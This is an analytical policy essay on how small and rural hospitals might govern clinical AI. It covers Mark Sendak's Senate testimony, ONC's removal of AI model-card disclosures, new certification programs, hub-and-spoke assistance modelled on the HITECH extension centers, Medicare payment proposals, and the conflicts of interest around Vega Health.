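CMS does not appear to have proposed a condition of participation on AI. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, reported in August that private groups had been trying to set safeguards for AI while federal regulation lagged. CMS still uses conditions for other purposes. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Submits Comments on CMS Proposed Rule on Prohibiting 'Sex-Rejecting Procedures'* (2026) responds to a proposed condition that would prohibit hospitals from performing what CMS calls "sex-rejecting procedures" on children. The lack of an AI condition therefore probably reflects the agency's priorities more than any reluctance to use conditions of participation.

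Federal policy on disclosure has moved away from what Sendak wanted. He had told Wyden that companies could model their disclosures on HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees the certification of EHR software. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 the rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give its users 31 kinds of information, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known limits, the data it learned from and how well it performed.

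In October 2026, ONC finalized HTI-5, a rule that eliminates these AI "model cards", according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC had significantly scaled back its original plans for deregulation, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026), but it still cut the model cards. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28 and the rest on January 1, 2027, so the old requirement was still formally in force in early December.

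ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the new rule, argues that developers will have more time to support providers' technological needs and that more competition will give providers more choice. But a hospital that depends on its EHR vendor may well lose more than it gains. Vendors had to provide the 31 kinds of information, and without that requirement a hospital has to ask for them and may not get them. On Sendak's own account, though, the poorest hospitals may not lose much, because disclosure helps only hospitals with the time and knowledge to use it.

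In 2024, Mello noted that the Joint Commission had a voluntary certification for the responsible use of health data, and she proposed a similar one for AI. The Joint Commission launched one in June 2026. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that it recognizes organizations that can show effective data management, efforts to reduce risk and bias, monitoring and safety evaluation, and staff training. The Joint Commission's leaders said they had designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system, was the first to earn it. Its medical informatics chief told Hughes that the system had been refining its AI governance for years. Sendak's comparison with a highway would lead one to expect such a system to be first, though a single early case proves little.

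Mello also hoped that the Coalition for Health AI, a group with 1,400 members in 2024, would help develop shared standards. Hospitals now have more written guidance. Shroff (2026), in *AI Roundup*, reported in June on governance playbooks that aim to standardize AI adoption. But Health AI Partnership was already giving away similar material in 2024, and Sendak had found that it was not enough.

There has been some progress on reporting harm. Health care providers can now report AI-related risks to the patient safety organization ECRI, which opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Sendak also wanted companies to take reports from patients and publish what they did in response.

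It is unclear how much of the planned network of assurance laboratories was built. The certification and accreditation programs announced in 2026 examine how organizations manage AI rather than test products for them. On December 2, Jeffries (2026) reported in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the American College of Radiology would evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. A specialist society has taken on a version of the role that Cassidy had in mind, but because it will judge the facilities, they will still have to do the local work that he thought a small hospital could not manage.

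## What Sendak asked the government to pay for

A hospital that has to check its own AI needs people who can do the checking and technology to do it with. Sendak thought most hospitals would get neither without public money, and he called this need "more critical" than guardrails. In his written statement, Sendak asked Congress to invest in:

- **Technical assistance.** A national hub-and-spoke network would spread expertise from experienced organizations to those just starting with AI.
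- **Technology separate from the EHR.** A hospital would use it to test many AI products at once, connect the chosen ones to clinical work and keep monitoring them.
- **Training.** Clinical, technical and operational leaders would learn enough to govern AI in their own organizations.

He did not say how much any of these would cost or which agency should run them. He also gave few details about the training. His partnership's experience with free guides suggests that training would probably achieve little without the other two.

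### The market-failure argument

Sendak claimed in one sentence of his statement that a market failure was holding back sales of AI tools, and he cited only the STAT article as support. He explained part of his reasoning in written answers in the Senate Finance Committee's record. He told Grassley that the technology needed to run AI safely has high fixed costs, which an organization often spreads over many AI applications, and he told Wyden that funding for this technology should be separate from payment for using AI.

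Fixed costs might be a problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose the technology costs a hospital $300,000 a year however many tools it runs, and each good tool saves the hospital $50,000 a year after vendor fees. The hospital needs six good tools to break even. No single tool can justify the purchase, because it would cover only a sixth of the cost. The hospital also can't tell which tools are good until it has the technology to test them.

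But a high fixed cost is not by itself a market failure. If enough good tools exist, the hospital could borrow the money, or a company could build the technology once and rent it to many hospitals. The case for public money is stronger when something prevents this. A hospital that loses money every year may be unable to borrow, and some of the savings from the tools may go to others, such as Medicare, which spends less when a patient avoids kidney failure.

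Sepsis Watch is Sendak's best example. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health launches out of stealth*, only two health systems had deployed it by late 2025, after years of development and a multimillion-dollar federal grant to commercialize it. Sendak blamed the lack of a sales channel like that of EHR companies, which can switch on a new product for their existing customers. But hospitals may also have preferred a cheaper model from their EHR vendor, or wanted better evidence that Sepsis Watch saves lives. Still, the grant suggests that paying developers is not enough when buyers cannot easily install and test the products.

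### How hubs would help spokes

Sendak told Carper that help for less experienced organizations "cannot just be content". His model was Project ECHO, in which specialists meet regularly by video with local clinicians, who present cases and keep treating their own patients. Sendak and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper on health equity that Project ECHO supports chronic disease care in rural areas and prisons. His written statement also cited a Duke network that helps other hospitals use antibiotics appropriately.

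For AI, a hub might be a medical center that already runs a sepsis tool. The center could help a community hospital compare products, plan a silent trial, decide when the tool should raise an alert and work out what to do if its accuracy falls. The community hospital would still make the decisions.

Thune asked in writing what such a network might look like. Sendak replied that the hubs would agree on best practices and commit themselves to helping the spokes. He saw several advantages over a central testing body:

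- If one hub had to stop work, others could take over its spokes remotely.
- Hubs could try different methods at the same time, and the successful ones would spread.
- Developers would have several ways into the market, so a product that suited only a few hospitals could start with one hub.

These are reasonable arguments, but he offered no evidence for them. He also called the model "highly scalable", which is doubtful because each new spoke takes up the time of hub staff, who are the same kind of scarce specialists that small hospitals can't hire.

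The comparison with Project ECHO also has a weakness. Sendak and colleagues distinguished between cases where experts know the best practice but are scarce and cases where organizations still have to work it out together. They put Project ECHO in the first group. AI governance is at least partly in the second, since even the partnership's members had no common way to assess equity. Hubs would therefore have to teach methods they were still developing.

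Mello was more pessimistic about the spokes, telling Grassley that small rural facilities were unlikely to develop much AI expertise soon, "even with financial help". She thought they should train their own staff to use each tool and fit it into their work, but leave much of the evaluation to larger organizations. The two proposals differ on how much a small hospital should eventually be able to do without help, though they might look similar in practice because a hub could do much of the hospital's testing.

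### Thune's bill

Thune told Sendak that "my bill supports this approach as well", but did not name the bill. He probably meant the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, which he had introduced with Senator Amy Klobuchar and six others. That bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write recommendations for other federal agencies on managing AI risks in their own sectors. The table of contents of the bill as introduced includes nothing about helping hospitals.

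If this was the bill, Thune may have been thinking of a hub-and-spoke network in which a central standards institute advises specialized regulators, whereas Sendak was describing hospitals that help other hospitals. Thune had begun his question by warning against duplicate regulation and noting that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates some medical AI.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, as Thune announced in *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). The committee formally reported it to the full Senate on December 18, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

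### The EHR precedent

Sendak told the committee that Congress had solved this kind of problem before. In 2009 it passed the HITECH Act, which offered payments to hospitals and doctors who adopted EHRs. The government also funded 62 regional extension centers, which helped small providers choose a vendor, protect patients' privacy, train staff and meet the conditions for payment. The incentive payments totaled more than $30 billion, while the centers cost less than $1 billion. Sendak's hub-and-spoke network resembles the centers, but the program's success may have depended mostly on the incentive payments.

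Sendak and more than 40 co-authors developed the comparison in a later paper, *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim et al., 2025). They cite an evaluation which found that 89% of the centers' participants had adopted all or part of an EHR by 2014, compared with 58% of non-participants. They conclude that money alone could not have spread EHRs everywhere. Providers who sought help from a center were probably keener on EHRs to begin with, so it is unclear how much of the difference the centers caused.

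The program reached some providers more slowly than others. A 2012 study that Gulamali and colleagues cite found that small, rural and non-teaching hospitals were still slow to adopt EHRs. The gap between hospitals had nearly closed by 2017, when 93% of small rural hospitals and 99% of large ones had certified health software. Doctors' offices were further behind, and more than 20% still had no certified EHR in 2021.

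This is a good record for getting software into hospitals, but a prediction model can get worse without anyone noticing, whereas a hospital will notice if its EHR stops working. Gulamali and colleagues accept that programs for AI should measure safe and effective use rather than adoption alone. By that standard, the adoption figures are weak evidence of whether similar centers would work for AI.

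The EHR program also contributed to small hospitals' dependence on vendors for technical help, a problem Sendak wanted to solve. It gave these hospitals a strong reason to buy complex software from those vendors. A new program could repeat this if it paid hospitals to buy AI without paying for people who can judge it.

Gulamali and colleagues add telehealth as a second precedent. The federal government supported two national centers of excellence with $16.25 million over five years and also funded a group of regional resource centers. The share of physicians whose practices offered telehealth rose from about 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. Most of that increase probably came from the pandemic and from Medicare's decision to pay for more remote care, so it is weak evidence that the centers worked.

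### Who profits when patients stay well?

Even a hospital with the right technology and staff may lose money by using AI well. Sendak told Grassley that under fee-for-service payment, in which a provider earns money for each service, errors and complications can bring in revenue. When a tool prevents a complication, the hospital pays for the tool and also loses the income from treating the complication.

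An accountable care organization (ACO) has the opposite incentive, because it shares in the savings. Sendak's example was "population rounding", which Duke developed for the patients in its Medicare ACO. For kidney disease, it works like this:

1. An algorithm picks out patients whose disease is likely to get worse.
2. A kidney specialist reviews their cases.
3. The specialist sends recommendations to each patient's primary care doctor.
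4. The primary care doctor decides what to do and treats the patient.

The ACO pays for the specialist's time and for the technology. Sendak told Whitehouse that the idea for population rounding came from specialists, who kept seeing complications that earlier care could have prevented. Whitehouse had heard from a Rhode Island ACO that its primary care doctors controlled about 13% of patients' care, while the ACO was responsible for all of it. Population rounding helps with this problem by bringing some of the specialists into the ACO's effort.

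When Cornyn asked about successes in preventing chronic disease, Sendak listed algorithms for kidney disease, artery disease that can lead to amputation, heart attacks and the risk of death. The last of these prompts doctors to plan care with the patient. He gave no figures for complications avoided or money saved. But Duke's ACO had paid for population rounding for more than eight years, which suggests that its managers thought it was worth the cost.

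He also suggested to Cornyn that AI could lower Medicare's costs by reducing unnecessary tests, monitoring patients at home, finding cheaper drugs that are equally effective, and sending low-risk patients to outpatient surgery centers. Most of these were possibilities rather than things he said Duke was doing.

ACOs would not fully solve the payment problem. Baicker noted in her written statement that most highly cost-effective treatments still increase spending. An ACO has a clear financial reason to buy AI that saves money, but a weaker one to buy AI that improves health at an extra cost. Medicare's quality targets for ACOs only partly offset this. Small providers outside an ACO would also need other funding.

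### Paying for each use of AI

Shen, the Siemens Healthineers executive, wanted Medicare to pay separately for FDA-cleared AI services for five years, basing the payments on manufacturers' cost data. Shen argued that hospitals, especially rural ones, hesitate to invest because they can't predict what Medicare will pay, and that wider use would give CMS the data to judge what AI is worth.

Sendak also supported payment for AI, but on different terms. He told Grassley that CMS should favor products whose value had been shown in real hospitals. Hospitals would regularly report how well their tools performed, and CMS would pay a hospital less if a tool stopped being useful there. A group of clinicians, technical and business experts, and patients would advise the agency, which would also need to hire more people who had run AI in clinical care.

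Shen's plan would be simpler, but Medicare would have to pay for a product before it knew whether the product helped patients, and it would base its rates on figures from companies with a reason to report high costs. Sendak's plan would protect taxpayers better, but hospitals would have to produce the kind of performance data that he said most of them could not, and small hospitals would have too few cases for reliable results.

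Obermeyer proposed a middle option in which Medicare would announce a price for a useful kind of tool in advance, pay it only for products that passed an independent test, and lower it over time. This looks more practical for small hospitals, because they wouldn't have to do the main test themselves.

Payment for each use has another drawback for small hospitals. In the earlier example, the technology cost $300,000 a year. If Medicare paid $100 more per scan than the vendor charged, a hospital would need 3,000 scans a year to cover that cost. A large hospital could easily do that many, but a 25-bed hospital might not. Sendak's request for separate money to build the technology makes the most sense for small hospitals.

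### Five pilot sites

Sendak told Carper that his partnership would soon try the hub-and-spoke model. The partnership launched the Practice Network in 2024 with philanthropic money. The network helps community health centers in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota, and a community hospital in North Carolina. Each site chose one AI product; two chose note-taking tools, two chose products from their EHR vendor and one chose a medical device. Experts from the partnership hold monthly sessions on best practice and office hours for individual problems.

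North Country HealthCare, a health center in northern Arizona, works with the network. Health AI Partnership's *The Little Clinic That Could*, an announcement for an online talk, describes how North Country's rural clinic in Kingman adopted a note-taking tool while the organization built its AI governance from scratch. This shows that a small provider can do both, but the announcement doesn't cover whether the tool saved doctors time or made mistakes.

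Gulamali and colleagues used the pilot to propose a larger system. A coordinating center would match each spoke with suitable hubs, which could be law firms, technology companies, insurers or universities as well as hospitals. Each spoke would need a project manager, IT staff, data analysts, a clinician to lead the work and a senior executive to back it. Few small clinics have all these people, so under the proposal hubs and outside firms could fill some of the roles, which would make the help more useful but more expensive.

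In 2024, Sendak asked for Medicare controls and investment together, without saying which should come first. In the paper, he and his co-authors put investment first. They argue that if regulators required local testing before hospitals could do it, poorer organizations would have to go without AI. They cite a study that found only 61% of hospitals tested most or all of their AI products locally for accuracy, and only 44% for bias. A strict rule would therefore also affect many hospitals that are not especially poor.

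An independent evaluation of the pilot was under way when the paper appeared in October 2025, but it had no results yet. Five sites are also very few compared with the country's 1,500 community health centers and 6,200 hospitals. The authors wanted federal and state agencies to fund more trials within a year, and the partnership was working with two foundations to plan a program for California clinics.

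Some federal money could now pay for this kind of help. In July 2025, Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. The law lets states spend it on training and technical assistance for rural hospitals adopting technology, including AI. It is unclear how much they have spent on that. The program has many other purposes and does not create the national network that Sendak requested.

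### Sendak's company

Sendak now has a commercial interest in the need he described to the Senate. He is chief executive of Vega Health, which helps health systems choose, install and monitor AI. According to Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI*, he started the company in 2025 and launched it publicly that October with $4 million from Bessemer Venture Partners. He started it after he testified, so he could not have disclosed it to the committee.

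Vega sells a service close to the second investment on his list. It connects its platform to a hospital's records, tests AI models on the hospital's own patients and monitors the ones the hospital buys. It began with about a dozen models from Duke, including Sepsis Watch, and shares its revenue with the models' owners. Sendak told Fierce Healthcare that Health AI Partnership could not do this work because it is a nonprofit group within a university. He remains on the partnership's leadership council.

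Sendak told Axios that it was "impossible" for every organization to do all this on its own, much as Cassidy had objected to local governance in 2024. Sendak's view may not have changed much, since he had always wanted hospitals to have outside help, but he now also sells the kind of help he asked the government to pay for in 2024.

This creates two conflicts of interest. Gulamali and colleagues include technology companies among the possible hubs, so a company like Vega could benefit from the public money that Sendak and his co-authors were requesting in the month Vega launched. Vega also earns money from the models it tests and monitors. Duke University's *Vega Health Launches to Deliver on AI's Promise in Healthcare* describes the monitoring as "objective", and Sendak says the company will tell customers to stop paying for models that don't help. A hospital without its own data scientist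 would struggle to check that advice.

Vega also tests the market-failure argument. If a private company can make money by sharing this technology among small hospitals, those hospitals need less government help than Sendak suggested. Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health licenses AI models from Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation* reported that Vega was working with two community health systems, both of which include small critical access hospitals. That is a promising start, but those hospitals belong to larger systems that can share the cost, and an independent rural hospital would be harder to sell to. Sendak expected the first investment to last about two years, so the company has until roughly late 2027 to find enough hospitals that can pay.
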